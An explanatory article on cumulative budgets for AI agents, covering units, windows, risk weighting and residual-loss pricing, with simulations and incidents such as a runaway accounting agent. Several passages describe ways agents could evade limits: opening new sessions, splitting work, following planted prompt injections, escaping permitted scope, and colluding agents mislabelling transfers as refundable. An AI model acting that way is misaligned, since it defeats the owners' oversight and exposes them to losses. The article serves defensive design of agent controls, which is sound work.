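# Cumulative budgets for autonomous AI agents: units, windows, decay and resets

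## Why limits on single actions do not limit the total

A cumulative budget for an AI agent limits the total of what the agent does over some period, such as the dollars it spends in a day or the customer records it reads in a week. Most controls on agents apply to one action at a time. Businesses have long placed both kinds of limit on people. For example, a buyer may need approval for any order above a certain size and also have a fixed budget for the quarter. The limit on order size doesn't keep the buyer within the quarterly budget, because many orders that are each under the limit can together exceed it.

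### Agents, tool calls and permission checks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal in repeated steps. The model receives the goal and a list of tools. At each step it requests a tool, and the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Each request is a tool call, such as reading a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. A session is one continuous run of these steps, from the first instruction to the close, together with its record.

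Some agents run for long stretches without supervision. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems in software maintenance and back-office finance. A person gives the system a single goal, and it then finds its own work in issue trackers and message feeds, does it, stores what it learned and starts the next round. Agents can also start other agents. Anthropic's guide to its programming agent, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, defines a subagent as a separate instance of the model with its own context window (the text a model can draw on at one time), which takes a task and returns only the result. Several subagents can run in parallel, each with different permissions.

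Claude Code checks every tool call against rules written by the user before the call runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets the call through without manual approval, an ask rule prompts the user for confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the call. The program checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. Because the program enforces the rules, not the model, an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows. Users can also add hooks, which are their own scripts that run before the rules are checked and can deny a call. A hook that kept a running total would be a cumulative budget, but an ordinary permission rule checks each call without any record of earlier ones.

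### Three purchases of 90 dollars

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A company lets an agent buy office supplies, but requires approval for any purchase above 100 dollars and limits total spending to 250 dollars a day. The agent makes three purchases of 90 dollars in one day, for a total of 270 dollars. If the software checks only single purchases, it allows all three, even though together they exceed the daily limit.

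The case is invented, and three of the four authors work for a vendor of governance software, but the argument does not depend on either fact. A check that receives only the third purchase gives the same answer whether the agent has already spent 180 dollars that day or nothing. Making the check more accurate would not help, because it would still lack the total spent so far. Financial regulators encountered this problem with structuring, where a customer splits one large transaction into several small ones. Kurady and colleagues point out that the rules against structuring cover the whole series of transactions.

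The sum must also be up to date. In another of their examples, an insurer refers an account to a manager if its losses over the past five years exceed 250,000 dollars. The first document shows losses of 210,000 dollars, so the account passes the check. A later document adds a claim of 75,000 dollars, which brings the total to 285,000, but the system does not repeat the check and issues the quote automatically. The rule covered the total and the software applied it correctly, but only once. A cumulative budget therefore compares the total with the limit at every new action.

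People who approve actions one by one have the same difficulty. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes local violations, which are evident from the call itself (such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient), from cumulative violations, which can be detected only by looking at earlier events. Highlighting the recipient on the approval screen is enough to expose a forbidden transfer, but to catch a cumulative violation, the reviewer needs to know what the agent did earlier.

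### The parts of a cumulative budget

A cumulative budget has five parts. The unit is what the budget counts, such as dollars, tokens (the pieces of text by which providers bill the use of a model), calls, records or risk points. The charge is the amount that one action adds. The limit is the highest total the charges may reach, and the window is the period over which they add up. The account holder is the session, user, agent, tree of agents or organisation whose charges are totalled. The designer also chooses what the program does at the limit, which may be to refuse further actions, slow them down or send them to a person.

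Let S be the sum of the charges for all the account holder's actions in the current window, c the charge for the next action and L the limit. The next action goes ahead only if S + c ≤ L. In the office-supply case, the account holder is the purchasing agent, the charge is the price in dollars, the window is the day and L is 250. The first two purchases bring S to 180. The third, at 90 dollars, would bring the total to 270, which is over the limit, so the response applies. An order for 70 dollars would still pass, because the total would be exactly 250.

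The same three purchases can come out differently if one part of the budget changes. If each session has its own account, an agent that opens a new session for every order starts from zero each time, and all three go through. They also go through under an hourly window if the orders are far enough apart, or under a limit of three orders a day, which would also allow three orders of 99 dollars. When several agents are at work, the choice of account holder determines whether any account records the total. *Matoi* (2026), a proposal for authorising agent actions, gives the example of two refunds that each stay within a 100-dollar limit per operation but together exceed a 100-dollar limit on the total. If two workers make one refund each, neither worker's own history shows the breach, so *Matoi* evaluates a shared budget over their joint history.

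Working systems already keep such accounts for money. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway, a server that a company's calls to language models pass through to reach the providers. The gateway records each person's spending on each model per day, week or month, in millionths of a dollar. To apply a budget rule, it adds up the person's spending on the models the rule covers and divides the sum by the cap.

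### When checks sometimes fail

The three purchases went wrong although every check worked perfectly. Real checks also make mistakes, and repetition multiplies the chances for one. Suppose that an agent does N runs, and that on each of them, whatever happened before, the chance that something goes wrong is at least e. The first run then goes well with probability at most 1 − e. Given that it did, the second also goes well with probability at most 1 − e, and so on, which makes the probability of N clean runs in a row at most (1 − e)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore at least

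1 − (1 − e)^N.

If each run independently has a 5 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 48.7 per cent after thirteen runs, 51.2 per cent after fourteen and 92 per cent after fifty. Wu and colleagues make the same calculation: a defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks on a single task is more likely than not to have failed by the fourteenth. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure passes 50 per cent at run 69, so cutting the error rate to a fifth allows about five times as many runs.

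Wu and colleagues introduce the formula for independent runs, but the proof in their appendix uses only the weaker condition stated above, that the chance of failure stays at or above e after every possible history and that all N runs take place. That condition can still be false. A filter with fixed rules that blocks an attack once will block the same attack every time, so the chance of failure on a second attempt is zero. The measurements by Wu and colleagues look rather like this. They chained tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a public set of simulated tasks, into series of 5, 10 and 20 rounds and planted attacks in them. Against a defence that starts afresh each round, the attacks succeeded in 2.9 per cent of the five-round series and 6.2 per cent of both the ten-round and twenty-round series. A steady rate that gave 2.9 per cent over five rounds would have given about 11 per cent over twenty.

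The curve also flattens when a run can end well. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a run as a series of attempts, each of which may end it in approved completion, in a safe stop or in an escape, meaning an action with effects outside the permitted scope. If the chance of escape per attempt is a constant e, and the chance that the run ends in any of these ways is h, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

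F = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K],

which never rises above e/h. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of escape and a 15 per cent chance of a harmless ending at each attempt tops out at one in four, however many attempts it gets.

That ceiling applies to a single run. Risk compounds again across many agents, with F in place of e. If fifty agents each have a 1 per cent chance of escape and behave independently, the chance that at least one escapes is about 39 per cent. Independence does matter here, because agents that share a model, a task or an environment can fail together. Bouke shows that without independence the true figure could be anywhere between F and N × F, in this case between 1 and 50 per cent. At the bottom of that range, either all fifty agents fail or none does, so the probability of at least one failure is low but does not reflect the size of the loss.

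### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated such a case in *The Irreversibility Budget*. A company runs fifty purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each may place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and a rate limit restricts how often it may order. The company tolerates 250,000 dollars of exposure over a trading day, measured as residual loss, which is the part of an order's value that the company cannot recover by cancelling or other means. The tolerated exposure is therefore far smaller than the total the agents may spend.

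The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. Each agent normally has a 0.05 per cent chance of proposing an order at each step. When a single price alert from a supplier reaches all fifty agents, that chance rises to 5 per cent for 50 steps. Order values vary around a median of about 15,000 dollars, and the company recovers three quarters of the value on average. The alert should produce about 125 proposals (50 agents × 50 steps × 0.05). If each order were of median size and a quarter of its value were lost, the total loss would be roughly 470,000 dollars.

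Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the day 300 times under each of two sets of controls. The first had only the cap on each order and each agent's rate limit. The second added a single account for the whole fleet. Before sending an order, the system charged that account 52 per cent of the order's value, a cautious estimate of the residual loss, and refused the order if the total would pass 250,000 dollars.

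The checks on single orders approved every purchase, and the fleet exceeded the loss tolerance in all 300 runs. Its losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about 600,000 dollars. With the shared budget, the fleet never exceeded the tolerance. Losses settled at around 0.48 of the tolerance because each order was charged at 52 per cent of its value but lost only 25 per cent on average. However, the budget allowed only 14 per cent of the orders triggered by the alert, and some of those it blocked may have been good purchases. Once the budget was used up, ordinary orders also had to wait for the next window.

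The agents in this simulation are random draws, not language models. Each charge comes from the same loss distribution that the simulator then samples, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this makes the budget look safer than it would with charges learned from experience. The factor of 2.4 depends on the strength of the alert and grows with the size of the fleet. Whatever the settings, no check in the first regime had access to the running sum, so none could refuse the order that took the fleet over the limit.

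The alert is the assumption that most needs evidence from outside the simulator, because fifty agents buying at unrelated times would be far less dangerous. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore examined 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. In one of them, AgentDojo, researchers plant a malicious instruction in material that agents read while working on different tasks. On average, a planted instruction led to the same outside effect in 84 per cent of the runs that shared it, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48 per cent. This suggests that agents do respond alike to a shared piece of text, at least when it is hostile, but it is less clear whether they would respond as uniformly to a genuine price alert.

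### Permissions, rate limits and alerts

A permission determines whether an agent may do something, and a budget determines how much of it the agent may do. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, uses the budget only to limit how much otherwise permitted work may run, never to authorise it. An agent with 200 dollars left may not send them to a forbidden recipient, and the purchasing fleet's budget blocked orders that every agent had permission to place. Each Claude Code subagent has its own permissions, but according to Anthropic its requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation.

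A rate limit caps how fast an agent acts, but the total it permits grows for as long as the agent runs and with every agent added. Ten orders a minute is a modest pace for software, yet it allows 14,400 orders a day. A budget without a rate limit lets an agent use up a month's allowance in a minute. The gateway described in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* offers both. Its per-minute limits protect capacity that many users share, its daily, weekly or monthly budgets limit spending, and it blocks a call when either limit is reached.

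An alert notifies someone that the total has reached a certain level but leaves the agent running. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of cost overruns by agents from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. The typical danger is a retry loop that spends a few cents per attempt and continues unnoticed; the most expensive case came to about 2,150 dollars for one user. Khan chose the projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. Many frameworks offer alerts in response, but these arrive after the provider has billed the call. That may be tolerable when a call costs a few cents. In the purchasing fleet, the alert-driven burst lasted 50 of the day's 1,000 steps, and a manager who read the warning at the end of it would have found the orders already with the suppliers.

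## What to count: money, tokens, calls, records and messages

The rule S + c ≤ L works with any quantity, but the quantity determines which mistakes the budget can stop. An agent can delete a thousand files while staying far below a dollar limit, or run up a large bill in a few calls.

### Five tests for a unit

A good unit has five properties, and every plain unit lacks at least one of them in some situation.

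- The program can work out the charge before the action runs, or at least a figure that the charge will not exceed. Otherwise it discovers the breach afterwards.
- Charges add up, so that two actions together cost the account the sum of what each costs alone.
- The agent cannot lower its total by splitting the work into smaller pieces or merging it into larger ones. Ten orders of 90 dollars and one order of 900 dollars add the same amount to a count of dollars, but not to a count of orders.
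- The program can tell which account the charge belongs to.
- The count rises with the harm that the owner fears.

Peak memory use does not add up across programs that run one after the other. If each needs two gigabytes, the peak is still two gigabytes. *Agent libOS* tracks peak memory alongside calls, bytes and processor time, but a limit on peak memory can only cap use at each moment rather than a running total.

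### Two kinds of money budget

A 20-dollar budget for an agent can limit either model cost, which is what the provider charges to run the agent, or the money the agent spends, transfers or refunds on its owner's behalf. If an agent uses 40 cents of model time to place a 50,000-dollar order, a 20-dollar limit on model cost would let it place fifty such orders, worth 2.5 million dollars in total. An agent that only summarises documents moves no money but can still run up a large model bill.

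Model costs can be added up across models and providers, even when the work is split. But before a call, the program can only put an upper bound on the cost, because the length of the model's answer isn't known. The cost also depends on the provider's prices, so the same work can cost more next month.

Attribution usually relies on the API key, the secret code a program uses to identify itself to the provider. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes how a criminal who supplied stolen keys to a resale service made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. The key's owner faced nearly a million dollars in charges. A meter inside the owner's agents would have missed these calls if they went straight to the provider, so a limit on model cost also has to apply to the key.

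That limit also has to block calls. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant whose forgotten public key let an attacker send more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill came to about $18,400, though the account had a budget of about $7 and a spending cap of $1,400.

The amount of money an agent moves is easier to know in advance, since an order or transfer normally has a price before it goes out. But it is a weak measure of harm. A 10,000 dollar payment to a fraudster adds as much to the total as one to a regular supplier. A refund lowers the total only if the budget counts net rather than gross amounts. An agent can also cause losses without making a payment, for instance by granting a discount or accepting a contract.

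### Tokens and running time

Tokens measure the same consumption as model cost but are unaffected by price changes. The program can count input tokens exactly, but only with the model's own tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the common estimate of four characters per token can be off by 20 to 40 per cent for code, structured data or languages other than English. Output is harder to predict because, as Khan points out, providers bill reasoning models for hidden reasoning tokens, which the caller's limit on output length does not bound. Output counts can be unreliable even after the call. *NatureBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on published scientific results, had incomplete output counts for some models and used the four-character estimate instead.

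An agent's token use also grows faster than its number of steps. At each step the program normally sends the model the whole history so far. If every step adds a tokens to that history, step k processes about k × a tokens, and n steps together process

a × n(n + 1)/2.

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model reprocesses the full history every time, 50 steps process about 2.6 million tokens and 100 steps about 10.1 million. Much of this is cached input, text that the provider has recently processed and can reuse at a lower price. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an experiment on whether agents can build cheap substitutes for themselves, therefore weights tokens by type. An output token counts as two uncached input tokens, a cached input token counts as a tenth of an uncached one, and each run may use 5 million weighted tokens.

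A token limit written into the prompt does not reliably cap token use. *Agent Contracts* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often exceeded a stated token budget when it was tight.

Running time is not known in advance, but a limit on it is easy to enforce because the program can stop an agent at any moment. Adding up time across agents requires choosing a definition, since five agents that work side by side for ten minutes use ten minutes of clock time but fifty minutes of agent time. Running time is only weakly linked to harm. An agent that waits all night for an approval uses up hours without doing anything, while the attacker with the stolen keys needed less than eight hours, which is within the ten hours that *Agent in a Bottle* allows its agents.

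### Tool calls and write calls

Tool calls are the easiest unit to count, since each call adds one to the total and the program that runs it knows which agent requested it. But a single shell command, which counts as one call, can delete a folder of 10,000 files or start a script that sends 10,000 requests. *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models ration a shared budget over a set of problems, partly solves this by counting the individual actions it finds in the agent's commands instead of the model's turns, so packing several commands into one turn doesn't lower the count. It doesn't count routine file operations, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a company's system a routine file operation could overwrite the only copy of a contract.

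The number of calls is also a poor measure of spending. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an estimate by OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, that the cost of one turn rises from about a tenth of a cent at the start of a session to about 50 cents by turn 100. If the rise were steady, the hundred turns would cost about 25 dollars, with three quarters of that spent in the second half. The security firm Forcepoint simulated a poisoned source that kept suggesting new subtopics to a research agent. Without limits, the agent made 500 calls, costing 10 dollars. With a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic stop, it made one call, costing 2 cents. Forcepoint set a fixed price of 2 cents per call, so in this simulation a call limit and a dollar limit would have been equivalent.

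Many designers count only write calls, which change something outside the agent, such as a file, a database entry or a mailbox. An agent that investigates a network fault may need hundreds of log queries before it changes one setting, and a limit on all calls could stop the investigation halfway. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, separates read-only from write-capable tools and sets an execution budget for each level of autonomy. The survey finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations, which is a reason to be stricter with writes.

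Counting write calls has the same merging problem as counting tool calls, and it misses harm done by reading, such as when an agent copies a customer database into its context. The program must also correctly classify each tool as read or write, which is difficult for a general tool such as a command line.

### Records and messages

A count of records is closer to a privacy officer's concern. But the number of rows a database query returns is known only after it runs, so the program can run a counting query first or cap the rows at what remains in the budget.

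The designer must also define a record. If a record is a file, a spreadsheet with 10,000 customers counts as one. If a record is a customer, the program can't simply add up the counts from separate queries, because two queries that return 600 customers each may cover anywhere from 600 to 1,200 people. It has to keep a list of the customers already counted and count only new ones. Without such a list, an agent that reads the same record ten times uses ten records of its budget, so it may be stopped too early but not too late.

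The recipient is a better unit than the message, because 10,000 separate emails and one email to 10,000 people then add the same amount to the total. A mailing list could count as one recipient because it has a single address, so the program must look up the number of members before it sends. The count still doesn't reflect content, so emailing a confidential contract to one competitor adds only one.

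### One message and 200 file reads

Suppose that an agent has 5,000 tokens of instructions and history. It writes a message of 400 tokens and sends it to 10,000 people through a mailing list, with one tool call. It then reads 200 files of 500 tokens each, one file per step, and the program sends the model the full history at every step. Ignoring the few tokens in each read request, the reads process 200 × 5,400 + 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) tokens, or about 11 million. Four meters, each with a plausible limit, give these results:

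| Meter | Charge for the message | Charge for the 200 reads | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 | 200 | 100 | The message goes out; the program refuses the 100th read |
| Tokens | 5,400 | about 11 million | 5 million | The message goes out; the program refuses the 132nd read |
| Write calls | 1 | 0 | 20 | The message and all the reads go ahead |
| Recipients | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | The program refuses the message; all the reads go ahead |

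Only the recipient meter stops the message. Tightening the limits on tool calls or write calls would not help, because any limit that allows one call allows this one. The tool-call and token meters rise sharply with the reads, which may be harmless. Even if cached input counts for a tenth, the reads come to about 1.2 million weighted tokens, over 200 times as many as the message.

None of the four units measures what the files contain. If each file held the records of 50 customers, the agent would have read the details of up to 10,000 people, and only a count of records would have shown this.

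### What a catalogue of overruns covers

Khan documents 63 confirmed overruns in model cost. Khan started from agent frameworks on the code-sharing site GitHub with at least 1,000 stars (endorsements by users), and kept 21 projects that either offered a budget setting or had a fault report whose title mentioned excess cost. Khan then searched their fault reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of the 167 candidates, 110 qualified because they gave a loss or token figure, described a specific mechanism, or contained a maintainer's acknowledgement. These were the 63 confirmed incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

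A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, sorted the reports again into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. The raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, and the boundary between an unfixed bug and a feature request was the hardest to draw. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.837. This is high, but it does not directly support the number 63, because Khan divided the reports into confirmed incidents, gaps, requests and borderline cases in a separate editorial step that does not follow mechanically from the four labels.

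Khan also grouped all 110 reports, not only the confirmed ones, by mechanism:

- retry loops (27 reports)
- costs that operators could not properly observe (22)
- context that grew out of control (13)
- growth in storage (13)
- frameworks with no working overall budget (12)
- delegation to many agents at once (11)
- provider settings that the framework silently dropped (6)
- images and other media that inflated the cost (6)

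Kappa for these groups was only 0.44, so the individual counts are rough. Some of the cases still show why the unit matters. In one, a single model call used up to 2 million tokens, which a call counter would have recorded as one call.

The catalogue covers only public projects in English. Because its selection favoured projects with known overruns, Khan also chose 20 agent projects by popularity alone and found candidate cases in 12 of them. That sample also contains 63 cases, but they are a different set from the catalogue's 63, and a single rater coded them from evidence that was often incomplete. The check makes it less likely that overruns are peculiar to the projects in the catalogue, but it does not give a rate per user or per run. The catalogue also excludes harm other than excess cost, such as mistaken payments or mass emails.

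### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultancy, includes a case study of a larger loss. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The loop led to about 50,000 dollars in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions, with no attacker involved. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a post on a software firm's blog, adds that the agent was reconciling a ledger for a financial company when it encountered a corrupted empty value and the formatting tool failed. The agent, which had direct read and write access to the billing databases, kept trying to correct the record.

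The calls cost a little over 3 dollars each on average. A limit of 500 dollars on model cost would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, and a limit of 200 calls would have stopped it at under 700 dollars. A time limit of one hour would not have stopped it. Calls and dollars are almost interchangeable here because the agent repeated similar work, as agents in retry loops tend to do. Neither unit measures the disrupted transactions. The company would have needed to cap changes to the billing databases to limit the disruption, or to give the agent no direct write access.

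### Separate limits or one combined number

A designer who counts several units can give each its own limit and allow an action only if S + c ≤ L holds for every unit. Alternatively, the designer can multiply each charge by a weight to convert it to a common unit, then apply one limit to the sum.

A single combined limit is tighter on mixed activity than separate limits, but it lets an agent trade one kind of activity for another. Suppose the separate limits are 100 dollars spent and 1,000 message recipients. An agent can reach both. If each dollar instead counts as one point and each recipient as a tenth of a point, with a single limit of 100 points, the agent can reach either maximum but not both. Spending 50 dollars leaves room for 500 recipients. An agent that spends nothing can use all its points on messages, whether or not anyone intended the spending allowance to be used that way.

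It makes sense to combine units when they draw on the same resource at a known exchange rate. Different types of token are the obvious example, since they are all charged on one bill. *Agent in a Bottle* merges them into one weighted total and keeps the ten-hour time limit separate, because there is no natural rate for converting hours into tokens.

Separate limits suit harms that cannot offset each other. Low model spending does not make it any safer to email 10,000 people. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a framework for analysing what agents consume, records resources, money and risk in separate fields. The risk field covers irreversible effects such as wrong writes and deletions, which do disproportionate harm but use so few tokens that they would barely change a total weighted by cost. Separate limits also make it immediately clear which kind of activity went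 too far, and different people can be responsible for them. For example, the finance department can set the limit on spending and the privacy officer the limit on records.

Adding limits causes more interruptions. If each of five limits wrongly stops 2 per cent of legitimate tasks, together they stop between 2 and 10 per cent, depending on how far the stopped tasks overlap. A few limits therefore work better than a limit on everything. An agent that pays invoices could have one limit on model cost, one on money paid out and one on changes to supplier records. Risk points combine unlike actions on a single scale of harm, which requires deciding, for example, how many emails to strangers equal one deleted file.

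## Weighting actions by risk: points and expected loss

A budget that counts every action as one treats a draft order that the agent later cancels the same as a five-year supply contract that it signs. Suppose the draft costs the company nothing and getting out of the contract costs $60,000. A limit of ten actions a day then permits daily losses of up to $600,000, yet it also stops an agent that has only prepared ten drafts. A limit of one action a day would cap the daily loss at $60,000, but the agent could hardly work. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler likewise argue that a flat count is unsafe if it undercounts irreversible actions and far too strict if it treats every action as the worst kind. The alternative is to make actions that can do more harm use up more of the budget.

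### A risk allowance for secret documents

Security researchers worked on risk budgets long before AI agents. In December 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, wrote a report on access to classified information, *Horizontal Integration*, for the Department of Defense. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), JASON proposed that the government first decide how many secret and top-secret documents it would accept losing each year. Neither number could be zero, because every operation carries some risk. The government should then share more information until it reached that level of risk. Such a budget is a target as well as a ceiling, since unused risk may mean someone went without information they needed.

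The existing system rated documents by the damage that disclosure could cause, whereas JASON wanted to rate each transaction. In JASON's example, reported by The Washington Times (2004), a cleared person who views a document once on a secure screen creates less risk than the same person with a paper copy. JASON suggested using a token as the unit, equal to the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance one document, on screen only, for one day. It didn't explain how to calculate the number of tokens for other kinds of access.

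In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues from IBM and the Department of Defense define the risk of an access as the probability of unauthorised disclosure multiplied by the damage it would cause. The system allows any access whose risk is below a lower boundary and refuses any above an upper one. In between, the access uses up part of the user's personal risk allowance, which works like a line of credit. The sum of all users' allowances caps the risk the organisation takes through these exceptions.

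In Cheng and colleagues' worked example, the damage grows tenfold with each level of sensitivity, and the probability of a leak rises as the document's level approaches and passes the reader's clearance. A reader cleared to level 5 has a 5.6 per cent chance of deliberately leaking a level-5 document and a 26.9 per cent chance of deliberately leaking a level-6 document. If the damage is 100,000 dollars for the level-5 document and 1 million for the level-6 document, the risks are about 5,600 and 269,000 dollars, a 48-fold increase. Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses, but they argue that every access rule depends on a guess and that it is better to state the guess explicitly.

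The line of credit has a weakness as a cumulative budget, because it counts only the part of each access's risk above the lower boundary. If that boundary is 5,000 dollars, a thousand accesses with a risk of 4,900 dollars each use none of the user's credit, although their combined risk is 4.9 million dollars. The team's prototype for System S, an IBM data-analysis system, avoids this by deducting the full risk of each query from the user's allowance.

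Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, trace the later history of the idea and conclude that few organisations adopted it. They suggest that ordinary permissions worked well enough for people, who act at a limited pace and have reason to fear the consequences of misuse. They think risk-based control suits agents better, because agents act at machine speed and consequences do not deter them. But their own system counts calls, write calls and tokens separately, without weighting actions by risk, and takes its limits from past runs.

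### A table of points

The simplest way to weight actions is to give each type a set number of risk points, much as licensing authorities do for driving offences. The owner of a purchasing agent might rate five actions as low, medium or high risk and then assign a number to each rating. The table shows two possible sets of numbers.

| Action | Rank | Points on a 1-2-3 scale | Points on a 1-3-9 scale |
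|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft order | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Correct a supplier's phone number | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Place an order that the supplier lets buyers cancel | Medium | 2 | 3 |
| Email a customer | Medium | 2 | 3 |
| Sign a supply contract | High | 3 | 9 |

Suppose the agent has two plans for the day. In the contract plan, it saves one draft and signs two contracts. In the routine plan, it saves two drafts, corrects one phone number, places two orders and emails one customer. On the 1-2-3 scale, the contract plan uses 7 points and the routine plan uses 9. On the 1-3-9 scale, the contract plan uses 19 points and the routine plan uses 12. A limit of 8 on the 1-2-3 scale would let the agent sign both contracts but stop the routine plan at its last action. A limit of 15 on the 1-3-9 scale would let the agent finish the routine plan but block the second contract.

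Both scales put the five actions in the same order, so the order alone can't determine which plan is riskier. The plans' totals also depend on how much riskier a contract is than an order. If a low-risk action is worth 1 point, a medium one m and a high one h, the contract plan totals 1 + 2h and the routine plan 3 + 3m. The contract plan has the higher total only if h is greater than 1 + 1.5m. With m at 2, the two plans tie when a contract is worth 4 points.

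The choice of point values doesn't always affect how two plans compare. If one plan has at least as many high-risk actions as another, at least as many of medium risk or above, and at least as many overall, its total is at least as high on every scale that respects the risk ranking. Neither plan here meets that condition relative to the other, because the contract plan has more high-risk actions and the routine plan has more actions overall.

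Adding points makes sense only if their ratios match the ratios of expected harm. Giving a contract 9 points and a draft 1 point implies that nine drafts do as much expected harm as one contract. An owner who disagrees should change the numbers. If each rank stands for a tenfold increase in loss, as in the example by Cheng and colleagues, the scale should be 1-10-100, and the contract plan uses 201 points, compared with 33.

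A fixed table also doesn't account for the size of an action. An order for 400 dollars and an order for 40,000 dollars both add 2 points on the first scale, so an agent can lower its total by merging small orders into large ones. The owner can correct this by assigning points per thousand dollars of value. A table is still practical because the program can look up the points before the action runs, staff can read the table and object to it, and nobody needs records of past losses to write it. It is therefore a reasonable start for actions such as sending emails or changing records, where losses are hard to express in money.

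### Pricing an order by its residual loss

Where the company can measure losses in money, it can base the charge on residual loss, as in the simulated purchasing fleet. The loss is uncertain when the agent acts, so the company must choose which possible loss to charge. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use a high quantile, known in finance as the value-at-risk, which the loss stays below in a chosen share of cases. At the 95 per cent level, the loss exceeds the charge for only one order in twenty.

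In that simulation, the share of an order's value v that the company recovers averages 75 per cent and follows a Beta(6, 2) distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The loss therefore exceeds 0.52v in 5 per cent of cases, so the system charges 0.52v.

An order of 15,000 dollars has an expected loss of 3,750 dollars and a charge of 7,800. The fleet's daily limit of 250,000 dollars allows 32 such orders, with a total expected loss of about 120,000 dollars. If the charge were the expected loss instead, the limit would allow 66 orders, with a total expected loss of 247,500 dollars. With independent losses, the total would then exceed the limit on more than four days in ten. The higher charge leaves room for above-average losses but allows only about half as many orders.

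### When prices are wrong

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the effect of wrong charges by multiplying every charge by the same factor. When charges were half the correct amount, the fleet's losses exceeded the company's tolerance in 32 per cent of runs. When they were four times the correct amount, the fleet could carry out actions worth only 5 per cent of the value that the agents proposed.

Half the correct price is 0.26v, which is almost equal to the average loss, so this experiment shows roughly what happens when a company charges expected loss. An account that is full at this price loses about 96 per cent of the tolerance on average, and ordinary variation causes some runs to exceed it. Halving all prices is equivalent to doubling the limit, because each dollar of the limit then covers twice as many orders. The simulation is consistent with this: losses exceeded the tolerance in 33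 per cent of runs when the prices were correct and the limit was twice the tolerance.

People notice weights that are too high sooner than weights that are too low, because the system refuses orders at once and staff can complain. When weights are too low, the account shows everything within the limit until the losses arrive. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side. This is sensible as long as someone reviews the refusals, but a manager tired of blocked orders may raise the limit for everything, including the actions whose weights were correct.

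If every action's point value is wrong by the same factor, the owner can correct the error by changing the limit, but this can't correct errors in the relative point values of different actions. If final payments are assigned half the points they should be and refundable orders are assigned twice the points they should be, tightening the limit blocks even more refundable orders, and loosening it allows even more final payments.

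Weighting types of action correctly relative to each other lets agents do more work at the same level of safety. On a mixture of refundable and final orders, a budget with a separate weight for each type let the fleet complete orders worth 1.8 times as much as under a cap on face value, and 1.7 times as much as under the best cap with one weight for all types. The advantage over the face-value cap comes from counting only the small part of a refundable order's value that the company is likely to lose. That advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike, so a company whose agents make only one kind of purchase would gain little from separate weights.

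### Who sets the price

Charging different kinds of action at different rates gives an agent a reason to mislabel its actions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated colluding agents that declared their transfers refundable to get the lower rate. About 1 million dollars went through, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77 per cent of runs. Splitting a payment was much less effective. With correct rates, an attacker who tried to move 1.5 million dollars in small pieces got only 459,000 dollars through, regardless of their size, because the charge depended on their total value.

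For this reason, the agent should not set an action's weight or choose the label that determines it. The agent may have read a planted instruction telling it to call a transfer refundable. Even without an attack, the estimate would come from the same model whose mistakes the budget is meant to limit. A model that wrongly thinks a deletion is easy to undo will attempt it and give it too low a weight.

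In the proposed design, a trusted program below the agent classifies each action by the tool called, the tool's signed specification, and the address and format of the request. Afterwards, it compares the charge with the settlement receipt, which shows how much money came back. If it can't identify an action, it applies the highest charge of any type that could match. An agent can still request a final transfer, but it can't have that transfer charged as refundable.

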